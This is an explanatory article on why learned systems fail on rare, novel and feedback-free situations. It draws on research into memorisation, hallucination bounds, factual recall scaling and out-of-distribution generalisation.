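# Why rare, novel and feedback-free situations remain hard for learned systems

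## What makes a situation hard to learn

A learned system is a computer program whose behaviour comes from examples or rewards, rather than from rules its developers wrote for each case. The developers choose a general structure with many adjustable numbers, then run an automatic procedure that sets those numbers so that the outputs fit a large body of data. Spam filters, chatbots such as ChatGPT and much of the software in driverless cars are learned systems.

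The approach works very well for tasks that come up often and that someone can mark right or wrong. It works less well elsewhere. Some researchers attribute this to a shortage of examples, and others to examples of the wrong kind, missing information about how earlier decisions turned out, or mistakes too harmful to learn from by trial and error. A situation is "hard" when a system's reliability in it stays well below the level needed, even while the system's average performance improves.

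### How training works

Most current systems are neural networks, made of layers of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a strength, called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, explains that training adjusts these weights whenever the network makes mistakes.

During training, a language model receives a passage of text up to some point and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. The training procedure compares this prediction with the actual next word and computes a loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual word, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.7 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. The procedure then calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise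 or lower the loss, and shifts the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats these steps over billions or trillions of examples.

What the procedure lowers is the average loss. With *n* training examples and losses ℓ₁ to ℓₙ, this is

average loss = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) / n

Statisticians call this quantity the empirical risk, and *A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization* (2026) explains the reasoning behind it. A developer would ideally minimise the expected loss over all the cases the system could meet, but nobody knows the true distribution of those cases, so the developer minimises the average loss over the available sample instead. The training distribution is the mix of situations the sample comes from, including how frequent each one is. Every example has the same weight in the average, so each kind of situation counts in proportion to how often it appears.

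Later stages of training often use rewards instead of example answers, a method called reinforcement learning. The model produces an answer, something scores it, and the training procedure changes the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. For mathematics and programming, the score can come from a verifier, an automatic check that an answer is correct, such as a unit test or a proof checker. No verifier exists for personal advice or essay quality, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, on people's preferences between answers and use it to provide the score. In both cases, the training target is still an average, now of the reward over the tasks the developers chose to include.

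### Generalisation and what test scores measure

To be of much use, a learned system has to generalise, which means performing well on cases outside its training data. The textbook chapter *Generalization* illustrates the problem with two students who prepare for an exam using old papers. One memorises every past answer, so she gets full marks if the exam repeats old questions but may do badly if it does not. The other has a poor memory but is good at spotting patterns, and scores about 90% on both old and new questions. Judging them by the old papers alone would favour the first student, even though the second is better prepared for new questions.

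For this reason developers hold back some of their data as a test set and measure the system's average error on it. If the test cases come independently from the same distribution as the training cases, this average is a fair estimate of the error on future cases from that distribution. It may not be a fair estimate for cases from elsewhere. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, explain that a model that cannot separate causes from coincidences will use whatever correlations are in the data. Those correlations also hold in a test set from the same source. Their examples from past competitions include medical images on which someone had drawn a circle around a worrying patch of skin. A system that had learned to look for the circle would do well on the test and badly in a clinic where nobody had drawn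 one.

Cases that come from the same mix as the training examples are in-distribution, and cases from a different mix are out-of-distribution (OOD). An in-distribution case can still be new, such as a photograph taken this morning and given to a system trained on similar photographs. A set of cases can also be OOD even if similar cases appeared in training. If a hospital trains a scan-reading system on mostly adult patients and a children's hospital then adopts it, the mix has changed even though the original data included some children. The theory behind test sets gives no guarantee for OOD cases. According to *Generalization*, any conclusion about performance after such a shift requires an assumption about how the old and new distributions are related.

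Even within the training distribution, a test score can hide a high error rate on rare cases because it is an average. Suppose 99% of the scans a system reads are routine, and it misreads 1% of these. The other 1% show unusual conditions, and it misreads half of them. The overall error rate is 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 50%, or about 1.5%. A hospital that knew only this figure could not tell how often the system fails patients with unusual conditions.

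Researchers compare systems using standard tests called benchmarks. The essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* reviews evidence that the ranking of image-recognition models carries over surprisingly well from one dataset to another. Their accuracy figures do not, even between similar datasets. A benchmark is therefore more reliable for judging which of two systems is better than for predicting that either will be right 95% of the time in a new setting.

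Language models add a further complication because their training data cover much of the internet and outsiders rarely know exactly what the data include. Sculley and colleagues argue that tests of such models should aim for novelty. They suggest imagining a ring around every training example and excluding any test question that falls inside one. This is difficult in practice because every major language model they had tested could give details of the standard test sets from Kaggle, the competition platform where most of them work. A model may therefore score well on a supposedly new question because the question was in its training data.

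### Four properties that are easy to confuse

Researchers often describe the abilities of AI systems as "jagged", meaning that the systems excel at some difficult tasks and fail at others that most people find simple. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring this against human performance. In its worked example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about two standard deviations above the human expert average on a mathematics competition and about one below the human average on a set of visual puzzles. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored above the human average on both. The example covers only two tasks and is meant as an illustration, but it suggests why lists of things that AI cannot do go out of date so quickly. It is more useful to ask what makes a situation difficult, and four properties need to be distinguished.

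A **rare** situation is one that the training distribution contains, but seldom. Any one rare kind of case may hardly affect the average, but together the many rare kinds, known as the tail of the distribution, can make up a sizeable share of all cases. Obscure facts are a good example. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. A birthday is conceptually simple, and anyone with access to the right record can check it quickly.

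A situation is **novel** if the training distribution contains nothing like it in the respect that matters. Almost every situation is new in some respect. A chess program meets unfamiliar positions in most games, but they are not novel in this sense because the pieces move as they always have. A change in how the knight moves would make the situation novel. Novel situations are always OOD, but an OOD set of cases may differ from the training data only in its proportions, as the scans from the children's hospital do.

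**Feedback** is information a learner receives about how good an action was, in time to change its behaviour. People and machines both learn well when feedback is prompt and accurate, but making many decisions does not ensure that it will be. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) describes a personnel manager who selects job candidates by test score. The manager sees how the successful candidates perform but never finds out how the rejected ones would have done. If the new recruits also get excellent mentors, the mentoring will partly explain their good results, and the test will look better than it is. The manager could make thousands of such decisions without discovering the error.

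**Irreversibility** means that nobody can repair the harm a mistake does, so learning from it comes too late. It is different from a lack of feedback. A technician who deletes the only copy of a database usually finds out at once, which may help the next technician but does not bring back the data. Unlike the other properties, irreversibility need not make the right answer harder to find, but it does mean that a system must be more reliable before anyone can sensibly let it act.

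The following table shows how the properties come apart.

| Situation | Rare? | Novel? | Poor feedback? | Irreversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving an obscure person's date of birth | Yes | No | No, a record settles it | No |
| Proving a new theorem | No | Yes | No, a proof checker settles it | No |
| Hiring an employee | No | No | Yes | Mostly no |
| Deleting the only copy of a file | No | No | No | Yes |
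| Going to war | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Some of these entries depend on how broadly one describes the situation. Proving theorems is a common task in current models' training data, so it is not listed as rare in the table, although the particular theorem is new. A decision to go to war is both rare and novel, because governments seldom face one and each involves a combination of weapons, alliances and leaders that has not occurred before. The feedback is poor because the consequences take years to emerge and nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise.

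The planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber described a class of policy problems in similar terms. Levine's *can AI solve "wicked problems"?* summarises their argument that such problems are unique, a chosen solution cannot be tested, experiments are impossible or unethical, and the results are irreversible. Rittel and Webber concluded that inductive reasoning, which draws general lessons from past cases, cannot work for these problems. This probably goes too far, because taken literally it would also rule out human experience as a guide. Wars do resemble earlier wars in some respects, though it is hard to know which resemblances will hold.

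Novelty alone is not the barrier either. At the end of 2026, the best AI systems solve problems that no one had solved before. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, long the most famous open problem in mathematics. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed its 17 million lines with several proof checkers. Only that February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* had listed mathematics that requires novel insight among the tasks that AI could not perform. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has also scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of unfamiliar games with unstated rules, though Faisal notes in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) that this took a setup adapted to the model and that the standard one yielded 70.3%. Both tasks were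 novel but lacked the other difficulties. A proof checker can accept or reject each attempt at a proof, the games respond to every move, and a failed attempt wastes little more than computing time. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, an analysis of an earlier model by the games' organisers, acknowledges that the environments have fixed mechanics and goals and lack the open-endedness of the real world.

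Distinguishing the properties matters in practice because a remedy for one may not help with another. Collecting more examples is an obvious response to rarity, but it would not help the personnel manager if all the new examples were again successful candidates. Hogarth and colleagues warn that larger samples may not help when past experience differs systematically from the present decision. In mathematics, a verifier can make up for a lack of precedents, but no such verifier exists for a decision to declare war. The question is therefore which of the four properties, alone or in combination, keeps a situation hard for systems already this capable.

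## Why rare cases are learned last

Rare cases are hard to learn partly because the average loss counts each kind of case in proportion to its frequency. If kind 1 makes up a fraction p₁ of the training distribution and the system's error rate on it is e₁, and so on for the other kinds, then

average error = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + p₃e₃ + …

Suppose a system is wrong half the time on one kind of case, which makes up 1 in 1,000 of all cases. Removing all those mistakes would lower the overall error rate by 0.05 percentage points. If that kind made up 1 in 10 million cases, removing them would lower it by 0.000005 points. A developer would gain more by cutting the error rate from 2% to 1.8% on a kind that makes up half of all cases, which would lower the overall rate by 0.1 points.

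Each training example shifts the model's weights a little, so the average shift due to one kind of case is its frequency multiplied by the shift from a single example. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of research on rare facts, calls this "gradient dilution". Adjustments for a rare fact are infrequent, and later adjustments for more common material often overwrite them. The survey also describes a tendency towards generic answers. A model that has seen little about a particular person from 18th-century France can often lower its loss by predicting that the person was a peasant, because most people from that time and place were.

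Rare examples have only a small influence on training, but a network with unlimited capacity could still fit them after fitting the common ones. Real networks have limited capacity. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites estimates that a language model can store two to four bits of factual knowledge per parameter (an adjustable number in the model). When a network cannot store everything, leaving out the rarest facts raises the average loss least.

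A rare kind of case may also be missing from the training data entirely. If cases are drawn independently, the chance that a kind with frequency p appears at least once in n cases is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. In a training set of one million cases, a kind with frequency 1 in 1,000 will appear about 1,000 times, but a kind with frequency 1 in 10 million has only about a 9.5% chance of appearing at all. The developer would need about 30 million cases to raise that chance to 95%.

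### Power laws and the missing mass

A single kind with a frequency of 1 in 10 million hardly matters to most users, but there can be a great many such kinds. In large collections of text and images, frequencies often follow a power law, in which a few kinds are very common and the frequencies of the rest decline slowly. Under Zipf's law, the best-known version, the second most common kind is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and the hundredth is a hundredth as frequent.

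*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) uses an example with 50,000 kinds of cases whose frequencies follow Zipf's law. The most common kind makes up about 9% of all cases, and the thousand most common make up about 66%. The other 49,000 kinds share the remaining 34%, and the rarest has a frequency of about 1 in 570,000. If a developer draws 50,000 training cases from this distribution, about 37,000 kinds will not appear. Together, these kinds make up about 17% of future cases. This share is the missing mass, the probability that the next case is of a kind never seen in training.

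That calculation requires the true frequencies, which a developer does not have. Alan Turing devised an estimate that needs only the sample, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is the number of singletons, or kinds that appear exactly once, divided by the total number of cases. If a birdwatcher has logged 200 birds, including 14 species seen only once, the estimated chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is 14/200, or 7%.

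The share of singletons approximates the missing mass because a rare kind adds, on average, almost the same amount to both. A kind with frequency p is absent from n cases with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so on average it adds p(1 − p)ⁿ to the missing mass. It appears exactly once with probability np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, so on average it adds p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ to the share of singletons. These amounts differ only by a factor of 1 − p, which is close to 1 for a rare kind. In Feldman's example, the sample will contain about 8,500 singletons among 50,000 cases, which again gives 17%.

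More data reduces the missing mass, but more slowly when the tail is longer. Doubling the sample to 100,000 cases would reduce it from 17% to about 12%. If there were five million kinds instead of 50,000, 50,000 cases would leave about 42% of the probability unseen, and 500,000 cases would still leave 28%.

The estimate assumes that future cases come from the same distribution as the sample, so it does not cover kinds of case that have zero probability in that distribution. It also gives only the combined probability of the unseen kinds. A developer who learns that the missing mass is 2% still does not know which cases make it up or how much harm a mistake on them would do.

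### Why accurate systems memorise single examples

Feldman proved that a system trained on long-tailed data has to memorise many individual examples to come close to the best possible accuracy, although a system that only stores its training examples may do poorly on anything else. He counts the label of a training example as memorised if the system gives that label after training on the full data set but would be unlikely to give it after training without that example.

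A large set of labelled bird photographs might include a single picture of a heron taken from directly below, with nothing else in the set similar enough to suggest its label. Photographs like it may occur with a frequency of around 1/n, where n is the size of the training set, in which case more are likely to turn up and storing the label will help with those. Or the photograph may be a freak whose like will almost never recur, in which case storing the label will bring practically no benefit. The learner cannot tell which is true from a single example. Storing a useless label loses almost no accuracy, while failing to store a useful one loses about 1/n, so the best policy is to store both kinds of label. Under a power law, kinds of photograph with frequencies near 1/n make up a sizeable share of all cases, so the choice of policy noticeably affects overall accuracy.

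In its simplest form, Feldman's theorem is

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × (expected number of singletons the system gets wrong)

The multiplier τ₁ is the frequency one should expect a kind to have, given that it appeared exactly once among n examples. If α stands for the frequency of a randomly chosen kind and E for an average over the possible frequencies, then

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

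The full theorem adds similar terms for kinds that appear twice, three times and so on.

In the Zipf example with 50,000 kinds and 50,000 training cases, τ₁ is about 0.47/n. With ten equally common labels, even the best possible system must guess on the missing mass, which is 17% of cases. Nine tenths of those guesses are wrong, so its error rate is about 15%. A system that does not memorise singletons also gets nine tenths of those wrong, which adds 0.9 × 17% × 0.47, or about 7 percentage points, and brings its error rate to around 22%.

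Feldman's argument extends to some examples with wrong labels. If nothing else in the data closely resembles a photograph, its given label is usually still the best guess, so the system should store it. The system should ignore a wrong label when the data contains many similar photographs, because it can infer the correct label from them.

Some of the evidence comes from research on differential privacy, a method that limits how much any one training example can affect the finished system and so prevents it from memorising singletons. Feldman cites experiments in which the method lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits and from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographs of house numbers. The extra mistakes fell mostly on unusual examples, and other work found larger losses for groups with less data. Privacy methods also add random noise to training, so lost memorisation may not account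 for the whole drop. Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang tested the effect of memorisation more directly by removing memorised examples from several image data sets and retraining the models. Accuracy fell significantly. They also found many pairs of unusual, similar-looking images, one in the training data and one in the test data, in which the model's accuracy on the test image depended on having been trained on the other.

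The theorem applies only where a system cannot work out the label from its other examples. Few people have added 48,317 to 2,906, but a system that has learned addition does not need to have seen that sum. Rarity is a much bigger problem for birthdays, local by-laws and the symptoms of unusual diseases, where no general rule gives the answer.

Many rare cases fall between these extremes because they are new combinations of parts the system has seen before. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, studied whether a part seen only once can be useful in a new combination. They trained small networks to add three digits shown as images. They then assigned each of ten unfamiliar handwritten characters a value from 0 to 9 and put each character in exactly one training example. They tested the networks on sums containing two of these characters,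 which had never appeared together.

A network that read each image separately and then added the results had a test loss of 0.18. When the researchers discouraged memorisation by penalising large weights, its test loss rose to 2.87, even though its training loss stayed below 0.03. Another network, which mixed the three images from its first layer, had a test loss of about 23 with or without the penalty.

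Zhou and colleagues also analysed a simpler linear model mathematically, with most training examples containing at most one rare feature. Once the model has learned the common features, the rest of the answer is the rare feature's contribution. A single example can therefore be enough, if the system keeps the parts separate. This suggests that rare combinations are less of a problem than the number of exact precedents would imply. However, the networks were small, the test reused the same ten character images as the training data, and every part had to appear in training at least once.

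### From singletons to false answers

Language models often make false statements about facts missing from their training data. Kalai and colleagues, whose birthday question appeared in the previous section, proved a lower bound on how often this happens. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear only once, they expect a model to give false answers on at least about 20% of birthday facts after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. The model may have memorised the facts that appear once and make its mistakes on others. As in the Good–Turing estimate, the share of facts that appear once indicates how many more are missing from the data.

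The proof starts by using the language model as a classifier that counts a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. If the model cannot separate true statements from false ones this way, it will also generate false ones, at a rate at least roughly twice the classifier's error rate. When a person's birthday is missing from the data, the model cannot tell the correct date from the 364 wrong ones.

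For facts that follow no pattern, the bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

false-answer rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of singletons, m is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question, and N is the number of training examples. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, the mismatch between the probabilities the model gives to statements and how often such statements occur. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is usually small after pretraining, because training would already have scaled some of the probabilities up or down if that reduced the loss.

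With a billion birthday examples, s at 20% and δ at zero, the bound is 20% − 0.5% − 0.5%, or about 19%. With only a million examples, the third term grows to almost 12% and the bound falls to about 8%. The drop means that the theorem guarantees less when the sample is small, not that less data produces fewer errors.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove that once a model gives some probability to statements outside its training data, more data alone cannot eliminate false statements. An earlier version of the theory left open the possibility that enough text could eliminate them, because under its basic assumptions the guaranteed error rate shrank as the data grew. The new proof applies to the same theoretical setting and assumes that, given the data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This assumption is reasonable for birthdays but fails for statements that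 a model can derive, such as a new sum or the next step in a proof, so the result does not limit how well a model can reason.

The bound also does not imply that a finished product must make things up. A model that always answered "I don't know" would never make a false statement. It would be badly calibrated as a model of text, so δ would be large and the bound would no longer imply that it makes false statements. Developers can use the later stages of training to make a model answer "I don't know" when it lacks the information, though it will then imitate its training data less closely.

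Kalai and colleagues blame tests for much of the remaining guessing. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank, a model that guesses will always score at least as well as one that abstains. Of ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. At a threshold of 90% the penalty is nine points, so a model that is 80% sure expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point from answering and would score better by abstaining. The penalty would discourage false answers but would not supply the missing facts.

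### How recall changes with frequency and size

In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) measured recall by asking 38 language models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million published works, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32. The researchers used software to look for publications matching 8,913 references, and a language model to judge whether each reference was relevant. They multiplied authenticity by relevance to get a quality score between 0 and 1.

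They then fitted a formula to the results of 16 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀P + 0.46 log₁₀S − 5.19)

P is the number of parameters in billions, and S is the number of published works on the topic. S stands in for how often the topic appears in the training data, which is unknown. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The formula gives the following scores.

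| Model size | 1,000,000 works on the topic | 10,000 works | 100 works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| 70 billion parameters | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| 405 billion parameters | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.40 |

If a topic has a tenth as many works, the expression in brackets falls by 0.46. To make up for this, log₁₀P must rise by 0.46/1.48, or about 0.31, so the model must be about twice as large. For a topic a thousand times rarer, the model must be almost nine times as large.

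The doubling probably understates how much larger a model must be to learn an individual fact that appears a tenth as often. Smith and colleagues point out that additional papers on a topic mostly introduce new facts and do less to repeat old ones. A topic with a tenth as many papers may therefore mention each of its main facts much more than a tenth as often.

DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model in the study at 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that raising the lower score to 0.90 would take about 50 trillion parameters, some 30 times as many. The rounded coefficients above give about 33 trillion, so this estimate is rough. Model size alone accounts for 42% of the variation in scores, and the full formula accounts for 60%. Models of the same size sometimes differed considerably, presumably because their developers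 trained them differently.

The researchers suggest that a network stores more concepts than it has separate dimensions to represent them, so the representations overlap and retrieving one brings in some interference from others. Frequent concepts leave a strong enough signal to stand out from this interference, while rare ones get lost in it. A larger network has more room, which reduces the interference and lets it retrieve rarer concepts. The data fit this account but do not prove it, because the study did not vary the training data directly.

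The kinds of mistake also changed with model size. One of the smallest models produced nine references on political science, eight of which were the same 1971 book with different publication years. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters mainly recalled famous papers. Those it got right had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. Larger models learn more of the rare cases, but they still learn the more common of these first.

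Better training methods seem to have done little to help models of a given size recall obscure facts. Li tested models on 1,400 factual questions in seven tiers of obscurity, designed so that a model could not reason its way to the answers. Across 93 models with known sizes, a tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score. Li then compared 100 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, released between September 2023 and June 2026. At a fixed size, scores rose by 0.13 points a month, which was statistically indistinguishable from no gain. By contrast, models of a given size improved by about two points a month on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions that rely more on reasoning.

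Li concludes that developers have found ways to fit more reasoning ability into a given number of parameters but have not done the same for arbitrary facts. The uncertainty range allows for an improvement in factual recall of up to four points a year, so "little or no progress" is a safer reading than "no progress". Even four points is far below the same trend for reasoning, which is about 24 points a year. Letting models reason at length before answering raised their factual scores by 2.3 points on average, but it did not help on the most obscure questions.

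Li's results also suggest that how often a fact appears matters more than how famous its subject is. For the most prominent institutions and places in the test, models knew 73% of names but only 47% of dates, such as the year a bridge opened. For the most obscure ones, the figures were 30% and 26%. Almost every text about a famous bridge includes its name, but few include the year it opened. Models also tended to guess at dates, giving wrong answers to between 37% and 47% of questions about years, compared with under 1% of questions about capital cities.

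Some newer models scored lower than their predecessors in Li's test. Anthropic's Claude Opus fell from 73.5% in version 4.6 to 61.9% in version 4.8. The later versions declined to answer more often, and the test scored refusals as zero, the same as wrong answers, so the drop probably reflects greater caution more than lost knowledge. A proper comparison of models has to measure their knowledge separately from how they respond when they don't know the answer.

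### Guessing, admitting ignorance and looking things up

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures both. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original version of its test, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and business. The current version has 3,000, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, after the firm removed questions that had become too easy. Alongside accuracy, the firm reports a "hallucination rate":

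hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The denominator is every question the model did not get right, so the rate measures how often it answered wrongly when it should have admitted ignorance. A model that refused every question would have a rate of zero, so the rate means little without the accuracy score.

When the test came out in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that all but three models were more likely to give a false answer than a correct one. Some newer models rarely guess. On the revised test, two versions of Google's Gemini 4 had the lowest rates, at 4% (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*). A very small model, LFM3-1.7B, came next at 8%, which suggests that a model doesn't need to know much to recognise when it doesn't know an answer.

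Models that know a great deal also guess. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy on the revised test, at 79%. Its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, was 67, so it must have answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, more than half of the 21% it did not get right. The contrast with Gemini 4 shows that developers can train most of this guessing away, and that it is not an unavoidable result of rare training data.

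A model that detects that it lacks a fact can also look it up in a search engine or database. Smith and colleagues recommend this for the rarest topics, where making the model larger is an inefficient way to add a few facts. The model then needs only to find the relevant record and read it, and its training has given it constant practice at reading. This removes much of the disadvantage of rarity for obscure facts that someone has written down.

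Searching for an answer works only if the search finds the right record. Li checked the test's 345 questions about computer scientists and found that 59 involved a name shared with another well-cited researcher, so a search could easily have returned the wrong person. The model also has to run the search in the first place, which is less likely if it already has a plausible answer.

Looking things up helps least when the hard part is recognising what kind of case one is facing. Badhe and colleagues describe a study in which open-source models missed about 60% of patients' rare diseases, even though the prompt included the relevant symptoms. Newer models may do better, but recognising a disease is a different problem from recalling a birthday. A doctor or a model will consult a medical database's detailed entry on a rare disease only after suspecting that the patient has it.

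## Why training data does not settle behaviour in novel situations

In a novel situation, a system has no directly relevant examples, so its answer depends on the rule it has learned from other cases. Any set of examples is consistent with many rules that give different answers for cases outside the set. Philosophers call this problem underdetermination.

### Two rules that fit the same data

The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated the problem in 1946 with an invented word. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) defines "grue" as green until 1 January 2030 and blue thereafter. Every emerald examined so far fits both the claim that emeralds are green and the claim that they are grue, but from 2030 the first claim predicts green emeralds and the second predicts blue ones.

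Goodman argued that simplicity depends on vocabulary. "Green" seems simpler than "grue" because its definition does not mention a date. But if "grue" means green until 2030 and blue thereafter, and "bleen" means blue until 2030 and green thereafter, people who grew up with those words would have to define green as "grue until 2030 and bleen thereafter", and green would seem contrived to them.

Aaronson and colleagues give a modern version. A neural network learns to tell photos of cats from photos of dogs, and in every training photo the top-left pixel happens to be red. The network then receives photos in which that pixel is yellow. The table compares two rules the network could have learned.

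| Photo | Sensible rule | Reversing rule: swap the answer if the corner is yellow |
|---|---|---|
| Cat, red corner | Cat | Cat |
| Dog, red corner | Dog | Dog |
| Cat, yellow corner | Cat | Dog |
| Dog, yellow corner | Dog | Cat |

Both rules give the right answer for every training photo, and a neural network can represent one almost as easily as the other. A million more photos with red corners would not help to choose between them, but one labelled photo with a yellow corner would.

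Few people expect a real classifier to reverse its answers because of one pixel. If it doesn't, the reason must be something other than the training data. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some rules over others that fit the data equally well.

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, show by counting that no learner can generalise without preferring some rules over others. In their example, an unknown rule turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range, and the learner sees that it leaves 4, 8 and 11 unchanged. Most people would guess that it also leaves 0 unchanged, but the rule "take x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) and keep the remainder after dividing by 19" fits the same three examples and turns 0 into 9. About 288 quintillion rules fit, and they are split equally among the 19 possible answers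 for 0, so a learner with no preference among them could only guess.

Past experience cannot be the original source of the preference either. Ebtekar and colleagues apply the same count to a series of learning problems. A record of which preferences worked on earlier problems is also a finite set of examples, so it does not determine which preferences will work on the next problem.

### What the classical guarantee covers

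Learning theory does offer guarantees for examples drawn from the training distribution. If a rule is wrong on 1% of that distribution, the chance that it fits 1,000 independent examples is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000, so a rule that fits them all probably has an error rate below 1%. A learner that can choose among many rules is more likely to find a bad one that fits by luck, so a more flexible learner needs more examples.

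Anselm Blumer and colleagues made this precise in 1989. They measured flexibility by the VC dimension, d, which is the largest number of cases that the available rules can label in every possible way. The number of training examples, m, must satisfy

m ≥ (C × d / ε) × log(1/(δε))

Here ε is the error rate the developer will accept, δ is the accepted risk of drawing a misleading sample, and C is a constant. If the true rule is among those available, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every available rule that fits all m examples is right on at least a fraction 1 − ε of new cases.

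The guarantee, like a test score, covers only new cases from the training distribution. The reversing rule satisfies it because the rule makes no mistakes on photos with red corners, but the theorem does not apply to photos with yellow ones. Aaronson and colleagues add that modern networks are usually too flexible, relative to the size of their training sets, for the theorem to explain even their success on familiar kinds of cases.

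Their extension to new distributions uses a quantity from earlier research called the weight ratio, written ρ:

ρ(ε) = the lowest value of (probability of E in training) / (probability of E in use)

E can be any set of cases that has a probability of at least ε in use. The ratio cannot exceed 1, because the set of all cases has a probability of 1 in both settings. If a rule is wrong on a fraction ε of the cases in use, those cases must make up at least ε × ρ of the training distribution, where the training examples have a chance of exposing the error. The guarantee therefore still holds with ερ in place of ε:

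m ≥ (C × d / (ερ)) × log(1/(δερ))

Suppose a kind of case makes up 1% of use but only one in a million training examples, and the developer will accept an error rate of 1%. Dividing the case's share of training examples by its share of use gives 0.000001/0.01, or 1/10,000. The weight ratio is at most that, since some other set of cases might have a lower value. The number of examples needed for the guarantee therefore grows at least 10,000-fold. With δ at 5%, the logarithm raises this to about 22,000-fold. A system may do well with far less data, because the formula gives a sufficient amount that isn't always necessary.

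If that kind of case never appears in training, the weight ratio is zero and the guarantee no longer holds, however many examples the developer collects from the same source. This is the mathematical difference between a rare situation and a novel one. A developer can handle a rare situation by collecting much more data, but a novel one requires either data from another source or an assumption.

### When a learned rule carries over

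Ratios of zero are common in practice, yet learned systems often cope with new settings. Aaronson and colleagues offer a partial explanation. They describe each case by a list of n features and call a rule k-sparse if it uses at most k of them. If the true rule is k-sparse and the learner considers only k-sparse rules, the number of examples required is

m ≥ C × ((d + k log n) / ε) × log(1/(δε))

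where d is now the VC dimension of the rules that apply to any k features. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, any such rule that fits all the examples will have an error rate of at most ε in every new setting where the relevant features have the same joint distribution as in training. All the other features can change in any way at all. The term k log n is the cost of finding out which features matter. It grows slowly, and increasing the number of features from a thousand to a million only doubles it.

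In one model of the grue problem, each stone's two features are the date someone sees it and whether it is an emerald or a sapphire. The "green" rule uses only the type of stone, while the "grue" rule also uses the date. A learner restricted to one feature cannot choose "grue". The rule it chooses will still work in 2030 if the proportions of emeralds and sapphires stay the same.

The relevant features include those used by the learned rule as well as those used by the true rule. Suppose the right answer always equals feature 1, and feature 2 is always 0 in training. The rule "feature 1, reversed if feature 2 is 1" fits every example. If feature 2 is always 1 in use, this rule is always wrong, even though feature 1 has the same distribution as in training. A developer who checks only the features that ought to matter could miss the problem, and the features the system uses are often hard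 to identify in a large neural network.

A weaker version of the theorem needs only a partial match, with the weight ratio calculated on the relevant features alone. Another version covers rules that depend on a few weighted combinations of features, since a network may spread one concept across many inputs. Neither version fully answers Goodman, because the theorem assumes that the world is already divided into sensible features. Someone could instead describe stones by the date and by a property that means "emerald" before 2030 and "sapphire" afterwards. With those features, the rule for "grue" would use one feature and the rule for "green" would need both.

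Aaronson and colleagues also trained a simple model on US census data to predict whether people in California earned more than $50,000 a year, then tested it on Texans. They used a penalty to control how many of the 711 columns of data the model drew on, and measured balanced accuracy, which gives high and low earners equal weight.

| Columns used | Accuracy on other Californians | Accuracy on Texans |
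|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| About 100 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| About 700 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

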